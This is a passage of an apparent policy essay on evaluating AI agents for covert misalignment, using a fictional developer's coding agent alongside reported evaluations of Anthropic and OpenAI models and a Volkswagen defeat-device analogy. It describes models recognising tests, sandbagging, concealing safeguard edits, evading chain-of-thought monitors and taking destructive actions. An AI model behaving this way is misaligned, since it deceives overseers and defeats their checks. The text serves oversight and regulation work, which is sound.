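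A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic reported this for Claude Mythos 5, and now uses tools that examine the model's internal activity as well as reading its reasoning. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the newer measure. An investigator using these tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears to have shaped something the model did. For Opus 5.5, 36% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 43% for the later Mythos 5.2.

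Different methods do not always give the same result. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the model's reasoning mentioned testing more than that of recent predecessors, while a second measure suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the second measure was wrong. Anthropic may be right, but a developer could easily get into the habit of trusting whichever measure it prefers.

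How often a model recognises a test does not show how much that recognition changes its behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of this effect, not even whether it made the model behave better or worse. The complaint is fair, because Opus 5.5's record audit results would mean much less if the model had behaved well mainly in the third or so of transcripts where it acted on its suspicion that it was being tested.

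In a 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's models to apply explicit rules against covert action, and compared their behaviour before and after. The trained models acted covertly much less often, but they also recognised tests more often, so some of the improvement may have been a reaction to the tests.

Larkfield could start by separating the runs in which the agent mentions being tested from those in which it doesn't. Suppose the agent mentions being tested in 600 of 2,000 runs and conceals an edit in 3 of those, but conceals an edit in 42 of the other 1,400. The overall rate of concealment is 2.25%, while the rate in runs where the agent doesn't mention a test is 3%. The second figure is probably the better guide to real use, unless the tasks that looked like tests also offered fewer chances to conceal anything. OpenAI did a version of this calculation for its replay.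 When it left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. This is somewhat reassuring, but the calculation cannot exclude tasks that a model recognized as tests without saying so.

A more direct experiment is to suppress the internal signal that accompanies recognition and repeat the test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7, the model became more deceptive. Suppressing a signal may also disturb the model's behaviour in other ways, so Larkfield would need to suppress an unrelated signal for comparison.

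The OpenAI models in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison behaved worse in tests than in real use, so Larkfield should not assume that recognising a test always makes the agent look better. If Larkfield reports only the share of runs in which the agent recognised the test and assures the regulator that it "took this into account", a reviewer should ask for the results with and without those runs.

### Examining the reasoning and the model's internal activity

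Larkfield can have a monitor read the agent's chain of thought, its actions, or both. OpenAI compares the three options by checking how often a monitor correctly identifies what the model did under each one. This measures the model's monitorability, or how much an overseer can learn from what the model writes and does.

Astra is less monitorable than Sol in most respects. Monitors given only the chain of thought did worse on Astra at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra tends to write less and leave out the evidence they need. Monitors given everything also did worse overall. Monitors given only the actions did better, but in one test OpenAI concluded that this was because Astra was less skilful than Sol at hiding its misconduct.

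Monitoring works better for some kinds of misconduct than for others. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage a reconstruction of the company's own systems, a sensitive monitor with access to the whole record caught nearly every attempt. In the sandbagging experiment with dangerous questions, the first layer of OpenAI's everyday monitoring system caught almost none of the deliberate errors from either model. This is because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model was ignorant or holding back, whereas disabling a safeguard is suspicious in itself.

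OpenAI concludes in its safety overview that developers need methods of auditing alignment beyond the chain of thought. It also argues that Astra's better behaviour in other tests made it safe to release despite the decline. This argument is open to question because those tests partly depend on monitors that read the same reasoning. In the replayed coding tasks, for example, OpenAI identified misconduct by judging the chain of thought, so a model that revealed less would be flagged less often even if it behaved no better. The planted-target test does not have this weakness, because an attack is visible in the model's actions.

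OpenAI's Astra model uses looped Transformers, a design in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes some specialists' fears that competitors will copy and extend the technique until nobody can follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's increased control over its chain of thought. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

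The main alternative source of evidence is the model's internal activity. Researchers often use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise a pattern in this activity, such as one that accompanies deception. In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, probes correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers across many tests. They also wrongly flagged harmless models, partly because of the double negatives, and the investigators found the results hard to trust.

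Probes can help distinguish between explanations for the same conduct. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated that it was aware the actions were wrong. If Larkfield found signs of the same awareness when its agent edited the approval rule, an honest mistake would be a much less likely explanation.

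Assessors can also look for a hidden objective directly. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective that it would not disclose, and asked teams to find it. Teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while a team that could only converse with the model did not. This is more encouraging for developers, who have all this access, than for outsiders. However, the teams knew that something was wrong with the model. Taylor and colleagues made their exercise harder by including harmless models, and the investigators' main failure was wrongly flagging them.

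Larkfield should check its monitors and probes on models with known problems before it trusts a clean result. If a monitor finds nothing in 10,000 runs but catches only one in ten planted cases of misbehavior, the agent could still have misbehaved dozens of times. The planted cases should vary, and some of the test models should be harmless.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Anthropic's automated evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they judge, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. OpenAI likewise used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor in many of its monitorability tests. To check for this, a reviewer can have people, or a model from another company, judge a random sample again without seeing the original verdicts.

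### Comparing the results with real use

Larkfield has two months of logs from its own engineers' use of the agent. It should read a random sample in full, because it cannot learn what its monitors missed from the cases they flagged. If the agent had no failures in 400 tests but left an edit to a safeguard out of its summary in 6 of 500 randomly chosen jobs, the tests probably differed from the real work in some important way.

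After release, Larkfield can add evidence from customers. Samwald and colleagues suggest methods including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, and monitoring of reasoning that outsiders cannot see. Customers' own monitoring may be less useful than Larkfield assumes, because the reasoning summaries that OpenAI provides to users can be missing. In AISI's tests of Astra, they were missing for up to 80% of some long hacking runs.

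Real use has already overturned or weakened some reassuring results. In its simulations, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research and very few refusals to help with it. OpenAI's researchers later noticed covert underperformance on such work. This may not have been deliberate sabotage, so it does not contradict AISI's finding, but it would have surprised anyone who had relied on the simulations. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" over the summer of 2026. When it disclosed its models' misbehaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after those incidents.

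The comparison has to be between similar kinds of work. OpenAI warns that its replay of employees' tasks is a better guide to risk inside the company than among customers. It also checked how realistic the replays were by asking another model to pick the genuine record from each pair. That model picked Astra's simulated version by mistake 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Larkfield's reviewer should ask for a similar check, and for a list of the jobs that Larkfield left out because it could not reconstruct them.

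### Recording what was not tested

Larkfield should record the specific limits of its testing, because a general admission that "testing has limits" does not help a regulator. For example, it could record that it ran no task longer than eight hours, never tested two agents working together, and could not examine internal activity during a third of the runs. It should also explain which conclusions would change if the missing tests went badly.

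The outside testers of Astra were open about the limits of their work. Apollo disclosed that it had three days for testing and could see the chain of thought on only two of them. AISI said it had not completed tests of how well others could monitor Astra when it acts as an agent. OpenAI added a caution to the system card six days after release, explaining that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that Astra would be reliable elsewhere. OpenAI would have done better to include this caution from the start.

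Anthropic presents its evidence differently. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 concludes that the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, and refers to the August risk report for the reasoning. That report breaks the conclusion into separate claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists specific ways the assessment could be wrong, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. This layout makes it easier to see which evidence supports which claim. But Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, so a reviewer would have to check that each claim still holds for it.

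Samwald and colleagues require developers to give the EU's AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding a systemic risk, and to describe how they ran and scored each test. Developers must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like, but they would almost never include misconduct that occurs once in 1,600 runs. Developers must separately supply any record that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but they decide which records are material. The AI Office can ask for a much larger random sample, and it should usually do so when the risk is covert misalignment.

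### Whether the European standards fit propensity

The Code's detailed standards apply to the full assessment that a developer must complete before placing a model on the market, and whenever the developer repeats that assessment later. Larkfield could use lighter, automated tests during the two months of internal use.

The Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test is internally valid if its result has the cause the evaluator thinks it has, and externally valid if the result holds outside the test. These are the right requirements for evaluations of propensity, but they are much harder to meet there. To show external validity, Larkfield would need to know how the agent behaves when it does not suspect a test. Reproducibility can also reduce external validity, because publishing a test so that others can repeat it makes future models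 more likely to learn to recognise it.

The rules on elicitation suit tests of capability better than tests of propensity. Developers must use state-of-the-art techniques and at least match the efforts of relevant people who might misuse the model. That is sensible when the worry is that a criminal will coax a dangerous answer out of the model, but it makes little sense in a search for a hidden objective, because coaxing distorts the result. The Code also requires tests to match the tools and setting in which people will use the model, and this is the requirement that an assessor of propensity should follow. The two requirements are compatible only if Larkfield runs separate tests for each purpose and labels them clearly.

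The Code's provisions on access have a similar difficulty. Under them, evaluators should receive, where appropriate, the chain of thought, data on internal activity and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The first two are valuable for assessing both capabilities and tendencies. A version without safety training is ideal for measuring capabilities, but its tendencies may be quite different from those of the released version. Larkfield's evaluators would also need the released version, and ideally some earlier versions from training to see when a tendency appeared.

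An evaluator can qualify by having a doctorate or equivalent research experience, by having designed a recognised test, or by having done three years of relevant work. The Code accepts equivalent experience in new fields, which matters here because few people have spent three years measuring whether models scheme. It does not expressly require the team to include anyone who knows the model's ordinary work. Larkfield would benefit from including an engineer who manages software releases, because they would notice an implausible approval rule before the agent did.

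The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and methods. Apollo had only three days with Astra, although OpenAI's internal teams may have had much longer. Twenty days is probably enough to run and debug a set of capability tests, but it is less likely to be enough for propensity tests, because evaluators may find that the model has recognised a test and have to rebuild it and start again.

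The most serious mismatch is in the Code's rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For loss of control, developers must define risk levels in terms of the model's capabilities and may also include its propensities. Larkfield could therefore set levels that ignore its agent's tendency to conceal edits, although it would still have to justify those levels.

A developer may also skip independent external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must not know of any difference between them, including in propensities, that it could reasonably foresee would materially increase the risk. A model could easily meet the first condition by sandbagging, and a developer might well meet the second because it had not looked for hidden goals.

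## What test results can prove

Suppose Larkfield tests its coding agent for covert conduct on 1,000 realistic tasks. Each task gives the agent a chance to weaken a safeguard and hide the change, and Larkfield's monitors flag nothing. Larkfield offers this result to a regulator as evidence that the agent is safe to sell. These figures are fictional, like all of Larkfield's, but the arithmetic would be the same for a real developer.

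### The highest rate a clean result allows

Call the agent's true rate of covert conduct p. The agent behaves well in a single task with probability 1 − p, and in n independent tasks with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally rule out any rate that would give a clean series less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the one that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

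For 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound is about 0.3%, so the agent could still hide about 3,000 changes in a million similar tasks. For Larkfield's original 400 clean runs, the upper bound was 0.75%.

The true rate may be far below the 0.3% bound, or zero. The 95% confidence level means that if the agent's rate were above 0.3%, fewer than one test series in 20 would come out clean. This does not give the agent a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how likely the agent was to be safe before testing.

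Larkfield can correct the bound for some known flaws in its tests. Suppose the agent recognised 20% of the runs as tests and would have behaved well in them whatever its aims. Those 200 runs provide no useful evidence, which leaves 800. Suppose also that the monitors catch only 80% of covert acts. The bound on acts the monitors would catch is about 0.37%, and dividing by 0.8 gives a bound of about 0.47% on all covert acts, or 4,700 in a million tasks. If Larkfield had promised to stay below one unreported change in ten thousand tasks, these corrections would raise the number of clean runs it needs from 30,000 to about 47,000.

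Larkfield has to estimate both corrections, and the bound depends heavily on them. If its monitors were as weak as the one that caught fewer than 11% of GPT-6 Astra's deliberate errors, the bound would be above 3%. The share of tests the model recognised is even harder to estimate, because Larkfield can count only the runs in which it noticed signs of recognition.

The bound also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates how many failures to expect in real use by multiplying a model's failure rate by the number of queries. It makes a separate estimate for each of three definitions of failure, from harmful outputs alone to a broad one that includes gibberish. Larkfield could report one bound for serious covert conduct and another for any misleading summary.

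A test result with a single failure needs the same care. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) imagine an agent that behaves well in 99.9% of 1,000 tempting situations, and they conclude that its rate of misaligned behaviour is at most 0.1%. But if the agent faced each situation once, 0.1% is only the best estimate, and the 95% upper bound is nearly five times as high.

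### When no correction works

If the agent recognised 95% of the tests, Larkfield would have 50 informative runs and a bound of about 7%. If it recognised all of them, Larkfield would have no informative runs, and the agent's rate in real use could be anything up to 100%.

An agent can also pass without recognising any tests. Balesni and colleagues point out that a scheming model might believe an opportunity is real but not worth the risk of getting caught. Or it might act on only one good opportunity in 10,000. Such an agent would have about a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 of Larkfield's tests, and would then misbehave about 100 times in a million similar tasks. Larkfield's bound of 0.3% would be correct, but even a rate well below it could be too high if a single act can cause serious harm.

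An agent that misbehaves only in a particular circumstance is a worse problem. Suppose the agent removes a safeguard only when the person who reviews its edits has left the company, and no test includes this. The bound then does not apply to real use, because the test tasks lack the circumstance that triggers the behavior.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a version of this for evaluators who see only a model's inputs and outputs. They cannot reliably estimate the risk in deployment unless their tests are expected to include the trigger many times. If the trigger appears in one task in 10,000, Larkfield's 1,000 tests would include it 0.1 times on average. Srivastava also shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model could respond to a secret signal no evaluator with realistic computing power could find. This worst case is more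 like a planted backdoor than a habit a model picked up from careless grading. It is therefore a poor reason to give up on testing, though it does support gathering evidence from outside the tests, such as by monitoring the model in real use.

The formula also assumes that runs are independent, and repeated runs usually aren't. Suppose Larkfield got its 1,000 runs by running 50 tasks 20 times each. If the agent's behaviour depends almost entirely on the task, the repeats add little information, so Larkfield has closer to 50 observations and the bound would be nearly 6%. A regulator should therefore ask how many different tasks a developer used and how it chose them.

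Tasks in real use are not independent either. All of Larkfield's customers run the same model, so one change to a common software tool could give thousands of copies of the agent the same opportunity to misbehave in the same week. An average rate of 3,000 events per million tasks could therefore mean events spread evenly over time or a crisis in which most of them happen at once.

A regulator can judge a clean result by asking how likely a dangerous agent would be to produce it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) weighs evidence in a similar way, by whether it would be more expected if the developer's claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a safe agent would always pass, and a regulator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Larkfield's agent has a hidden objective. If an agent with a hidden objective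 would fail half the time, a clean result lowers the 10% to about 5%. If such an agent acts on only one opportunity in 10,000, the result lowers it to about 9%. If such an agent would recognise every test and behave well, the figure remains 10%.

The 10% is a guess, and experts could reasonably start from very different figures. But they can agree that a test is uninformative if a dangerous agent would almost always pass it. Larkfield's checks on models with planted faults are therefore stronger evidence if those faults resemble the ones it worries about.

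Other kinds of evidence help most when they have different weaknesses. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that fixed tests, observation in real use and adversarial audits are more convincing together than any one alone. In the audits, AI agents search for faults in a model. OpenAI acknowledges that audit results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often a fault occurs in practice. If Larkfield used the same chain-of-thought monitor for all three, they would share its blind spots.

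### Safety cases for scheming

In a safety case, the developer must state the assumptions that connect the evidence to the conclusion. The case applies only "in a given context", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan put it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Larkfield might have a convincing argument for an agent that only suggests edits, but the same argument could fail for one that makes them.

Balesni and colleagues divide the risk from scheming into three factors:

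P(unacceptable outcome from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

Multiplying fictional values of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.01 gives 0.00045, or about one in 2,200. Balesni and colleagues warn that such numbers would very likely be miscalibrated, and use the formula mainly to organise the argument. A developer needs only one factor to be very small. But one hidden fault can distort the estimates of several factors, since a model that sandbags may look unable to scheme or to do much damage.

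#### The model cannot scheme

For this argument, the developer needs tests of whether the model can work out that people are overseeing it, see that deception would serve its goal, and carry out the deception. It also needs evidence that the model did not deliberately underperform on those tests. Balesni and colleagues distinguish visible scheming, which a monitor can read in the model's outputs, from scheming in disguised language or with no written reasoning. Scheming with no written reasoning is the hardest to rule out.

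Google DeepMind used an argument of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its situation, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues praised the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument, then spent about four person-months trying to show that the system was unsafe. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did poorly on the company's tests of stealth and awareness, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked these abilities in deployment. The stealth tests overlapped more than a reader might assume from their number, and the company had not ruled out sandbagging.

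They also disputed that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, an erroneous software release at the trading firm Knight Capital led to losses of more than $460 million after 45 minutes of trading. Neither change required concealment, because both went through privileged channels and the ordinary controls failed. These were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model would succeed, but they do mean that a developer cannot assume its ordinary checks would stop a harmful change.

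By late 2026, the argument is very hard to make for the most capable models. Astra's control over its written reasoning weakens the case that a monitor would notice scheming, though it does not prove that Astra can scheme. The argument may still work for smaller models, but only for a limited time, because developers are deliberately improving some of the abilities it assumes models lack, such as awareness of their situation.

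#### The model would not scheme

Here the developer argues that the model has no inclination to scheme, even if it could. One source of evidence is honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. They should be varied, convincing and more tempting than anything the model will meet in real use. The developer also needs a reliable way to tell whether the model is behaving well only to appear aligned. It could read the model's chain of thought or, if the model can reason without writing, probe its internal activity. No one has yet shown that such probes work reliably on models that scheme for reasons of their own.

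The developer can also argue that its training was unlikely to produce a scheming model. It would identify the features of training that led to scheming in experiments and show that its own training lacked them. For example, it would have to rule out features like OpenAI's grading tool that favoured covert refusal. This evidence is weaker still because researchers have no agreed list of these features.

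Balesni and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a safety case cannot rest mainly on the claim that a model would not scheme, though the claim can support other arguments. Their conclusion still seems right, given how heavily OpenAI relies on containment during training.

#### The model could not cause serious harm

The developer can instead accept that the model might scheme and argue that the consequences would be tolerable. If the model lacks dangerous skills, the developer may not need any safeguards. Tests for these skills have to go beyond the usual questions about helping criminals. They should cover whether the model can sabotage other AI systems, mislead safety researchers or pressure powerful people.

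That version of the argument is also failing for the best models. In August, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Developers of such models must therefore rely on safeguards.

To test safeguards, one team plays the attacker and may instruct or train the model to attack, while another team improves the defences. In Balesni and colleagues' fictional example, an agent tries to corrupt the training data it prepares for other models. Two monitoring schemes fail before a third succeeds. Automated monitors then miss 1% of attacks, and human reviewers fail to recognise 0.5% of those the monitors flag, so about 1.5% get through. Half of these fail because of the agent's own mistakes, so an attack has about a 0.75% chance of succeeding.

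This argument can hold even with some uncertainty about the model's aims, which makes it the most useful of the three in late 2026. Its weakest assumption is that the attacking team is at least as good at subverting the safeguards as the model would be. OpenAI said in November that it addresses this partly by having teams of its strongest models try to escape its research systems. But if those models held back, the systems would look more secure than they are. Safeguards can also deteriorate, for example when reviewers who have seen nothing wrong for months stop reading carefully.

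### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. For hidden objectives, it usually will be.

A law could require the developer to show that its model is safe. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, have proposed a similar rule, under which companies would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce this. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, but OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published. A regulator might therefore have to ask the developer whether its model was about to pass a threshold.

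It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the developer, because the developer holds most of the evidence. Choosing the standard of proof is difficult. Larkfield could never sell its agent if it had to prove that the agent has no hidden objective, but a duty it could meet with a few hundred clean tests would achieve very little.

The opposite approach is to let developers proceed unless the regulator can show danger. This protects companies from officials who act on a hunch. But the regulator will have no evidence of danger if the model conceals its behaviour well or the developer avoids looking for it.

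Regulators might respond by accepting weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be catastrophic. *Lessons from a Chimp* argues against this, because researchers who let the stakes influence how they assess evidence risk groupthink and confirmation bias. This is a good argument about how to assess evidence, but regulators would still have to decide how much risk to accept once the assessment is done.

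Suppose that releasing a dangerous agent would do 50 times as much harm as needlessly delaying a safe one. Release is then better only if the chance of danger is below one in 51, or about 2%. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not, a standard that would allow release at any chance of danger up to 50%. A regulator could therefore agree with sceptics that the evidence for a hidden objective is weak, put the chance at 5%, and still refuse to let Larkfield proceed. Larkfield would probably dispute the factor of 50, but that disagreement would be about the relative harms of release and delay, not about whether machines can scheme.

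A third approach shifts the burden when a warning sign appears. In August, after the Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra's cyber skills, OpenAI voluntarily held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run to gather what it called "more evidence of alignment", Help Net Security reported. A statute could list the signs that would require this, such as serious covert conduct in real use or a sharp drop in how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning. Balesni and colleagues suggest also watching for a larger model that does no better than its predecessor on tests of dangerous skills, since it may be sandbagging.

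Shifting the burden of proof to developers only after a warning sign limits delay to the cases that seem to need it. But the most worrying models may show no warning signs, and the developer will usually see any sign first. Developers of models above a compute threshold should therefore have some burden from the start. Larkfield would first have to show that its search could have found covert conduct above a stated rate. If a warning sign appeared, it would have to either show that the agent could not cause serious harm even with a hidden objective, or stop the use in question.

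### Acceptable risk under the European Code

The European Code largely puts the burden of proof on the developer. A signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable, and it must give the AI Office a detailed justification. It must also act if it can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable.

But the signatory also decides what "acceptable" means. For loss of control, it must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. Larkfield's tiers might range from hiding a single edit to maintaining a deception across many jobs. Larkfield could also define the highest tier so that no foreseeable model would reach it, but it would have to justify that choice to the AI Office.

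Having to set the criteria in advance limits this freedom somewhat. CSET notes that earlier reviews of AI companies found that almost none had defined acceptable risk thresholds. A signatory may still revise its framework, but it has to record how and why in a changelog. A regulator should look closely at any change that relaxes a limit shortly before a launch.

The Code also requires a safety margin, which must allow for weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments and the possibility that something subverts the safeguards. Larkfield's corrected bound of 0.47% is 47 times its limit of one unreported change in 10,000 tasks, so its tests have not shown that it meets the limit, let alone with a margin. Larkfield would have to run many more tests, rely on safeguards or admit that its limit is only an aspiration.

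Larkfield might prefer to argue that the new agent is no riskier than the last one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a template for arguments about marginal risk. Such an argument avoids estimating the total risk, but it relies on the earlier assessment being right. If the previous agent had a hidden objective that nobody found, showing that the new one is no riskier would prove very little.

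The Code's recitals endorse the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. The only consequence the recital spells out is that developers should consider current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. It does not explicitly require them to hold back when they are unsure, so a regulator would struggle to base a refusal on it alone.

### What a rating of "low" means

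Signatories may express their risk estimates in words. The Code gives "moderate" and "critical" as examples, and allows a rating such as "probability: unlikely". Anthropic also uses a word, "low", to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment.

Describing a risk in words can be less misleading than giving a number. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues used verbal grades in their review because the probabilities behind them were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. If Anthropic had put the risk at 0.3%, readers might have assumed that the figure came from a measurement.

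The word "low" is vague. One reader might take it to mean a chance of one in 100 and another one in 100,000, and it is unclear whether that chance is per year or over the life of the model. If the possible harm is a catastrophe, most people would consider one in 100 very high. A regulator should ask for a rough range, the period it covers, the harm in question and the evidence that most influenced the estimate. It should also ask for any counts the developer has made, such as the number of covert edits in a sample of real tasks.

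Changes in a rating may be more informative than the rating itself. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" shows a regulator that the company became less confident, even though neither term has a fixed value. The Code makes such changes easier to check, because a signatory must list the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its justification and update its report if one occurs. Larkfield's list might include its monitors missing more than a fifth of planted cases, or the agent recognising more than a fifth of its tests, since its bound of 0.47% depends on both rates.

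## How other fields assess concealment and rare failures

Regulators in other fields have long dealt with concealment and rare failures. Vehicle emissions law is the closest match for covert misalignment, because carmakers have sold cars that recognised an official test and behaved differently during it. Financial auditors look for deception by the people who supply their evidence. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of accidents that have hardly ever happened. Governments decide whom to trust with secrets, although nobody can measure loyalty.

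### Vehicle emissions

A carmaker must show that a new type of car's emissions stay within legal limits before it can sell the car. For decades, carmakers did this entirely in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Software could recognise the sequence because it was public and quite unlike ordinary driving.

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected emissions tests. It did so from inputs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the full emission controls on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, or up to nine times for those with 3-litre engines.

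In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements they had made on ordinary roads with portable equipment. Two Volkswagen models had far exceeded the limit, which repeating the official test would never have revealed. Volkswagen offered regulators technical excuses for more than a year. It admitted to cheating on the official test only after they refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

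The US federal rules in eCFR's *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution* define an "auxiliary emission control device" as any element of design, including software, that senses temperature, speed, gear or any other parameter in order to activate, adjust, delay or deactivate part of the emission controls. Such a device is a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in conditions that a driver could reasonably expect to meet in normal use. There are exceptions for conditions that the official tests substantially include, for protecting the vehicle against damage or accident, for starting the engine, and for some emergency vehicles.

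The EU's Regulation 715/2007 combines the two steps in one definition with almost the same wording. It bans defeat devices with three similar exceptions, but a carmaker relying on the engine-protection exception must also show that the device is needed for safe driving. The disclosure rules used to differ more. In the US, carmakers must disclose every auxiliary device, so they cannot withhold one by deciding for themselves that it is harmless. The ICCT (2016), a clean transport research organisation, pointed out that the EU definition had no such link to disclosure. The EU adopted a duty to declare auxiliary strategies that year.

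Under both definitions, an investigator asks whether the design senses some condition and then weakens a control. Engineers can examine both without asking what the car intends. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has also decided cases without asking whether the carmaker meant to cheat. In *GSMB Invest* (2022), an Austrian company had sued the dealer that sold it a Volkswagen. After a software update in 2017, the car's system for recirculating exhaust gas worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C and at altitudes below 1,000 metres. The dealer argued that all makers of diesels of that generation used such a "temperature window", and that the German authority had accepted it. The court held that normal use means real driving conditions in the EU, where temperatures below 15 °C are ordinary, so the software was a defeat device.

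The court interpreted the exception for engine protection strictly. A carmaker can rely on it only to avoid an immediate risk of damage that would create a specific hazard on the road, and only if no other technical solution existed when the authority approved the vehicle. High costs do not justify a defeat device, and one that operates for most of the year can never qualify for the exception. Sidley's *Environmental Update* (2021) describes a similar ruling from 2020, in a French case in which prosecutors alleged that a carmaker had deceived consumers. The court ruled that preventing an engine from clogging or ageing did not justify a defeat device.

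English law has since diverged. In July 2026 the High Court in London ruled on 20 sample vehicles from five manufacturers. According to Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026), Judge Sara Cockerill held that a defeat device must have an "intentional and/or impermissible purpose" of changing how the controls operate when it senses the test cycle. She found unlawful devices in only three models. Solicitors Journal's *High Court ruling leaves car owners uncertain* reports that if her reading is wrong, most of the sample vehicles contain unlawful devices. Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026) describes appeals as likely. In the United States, EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations* summarises the Clean Air Act as banning devices that "intentionally" circumvent standards, although the regulation's definition does not contain that word.

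Even the English test depends on the engineers' purpose. Someone at the carmaker wrote the instruction to behave differently during tests, but perhaps nobody wrote one for Larkfield's coding agent, because a model can learn during training to recognise tests. An AI law that followed the English test would miss this learned behaviour. A company could also argue that the EU phrase "element of design" does not cover behaviour that nobody designed. An AI version of the rule should therefore cover any tendency to weaken or evade safeguards more often outside tests than during them, whether a person put it there or training produced it.

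The American rules on proof are also worth copying. EPA may test a car in any conditions the car could reasonably be expected to meet in normal use. Once EPA selects a design for investigation, the maker must show that it does not unnecessarily weaken the emission controls, and must explain its algorithms on request.

One provision covers temperatures between those of the official tests. Carmakers test emissions in the cold, at about 20 °F (−7 °C), and at ordinary temperatures from 68 °F (20 °C) upwards. A car could pass both tests but pollute more at temperatures in between, so EPA draws a straight line between the two limits as a guideline. If the car's carbon monoxide at an intermediate temperature exceeds even the cold-test limit, EPA treats the car as having a defeat device without further investigation. For nitrogen oxides and organic gases, EPA presumes a defeat device, but the maker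 can offer evidence of another cause.

A regulator could use the same method with AI tests of varying realism. Suppose Larkfield's agent omits edits to safeguards from its summaries in 0.2% of obviously artificial tasks, 0.3% of replayed jobs and 1.2% of real ones. The regulator could presume that the agent responds to signs of a test unless Larkfield shows another cause, such as longer lists of changes in real jobs. Both sides would need a large sample, since 1.2% of 500 real jobs is only six cases.

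The EU also moved part of its testing out of the laboratory. Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass a test on public roads with portable measuring equipment. At first the law let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly because the portable equipment was less precise. Larkfield's regulator would probably need to make a similar allowance, because records of real jobs are messier than test results.

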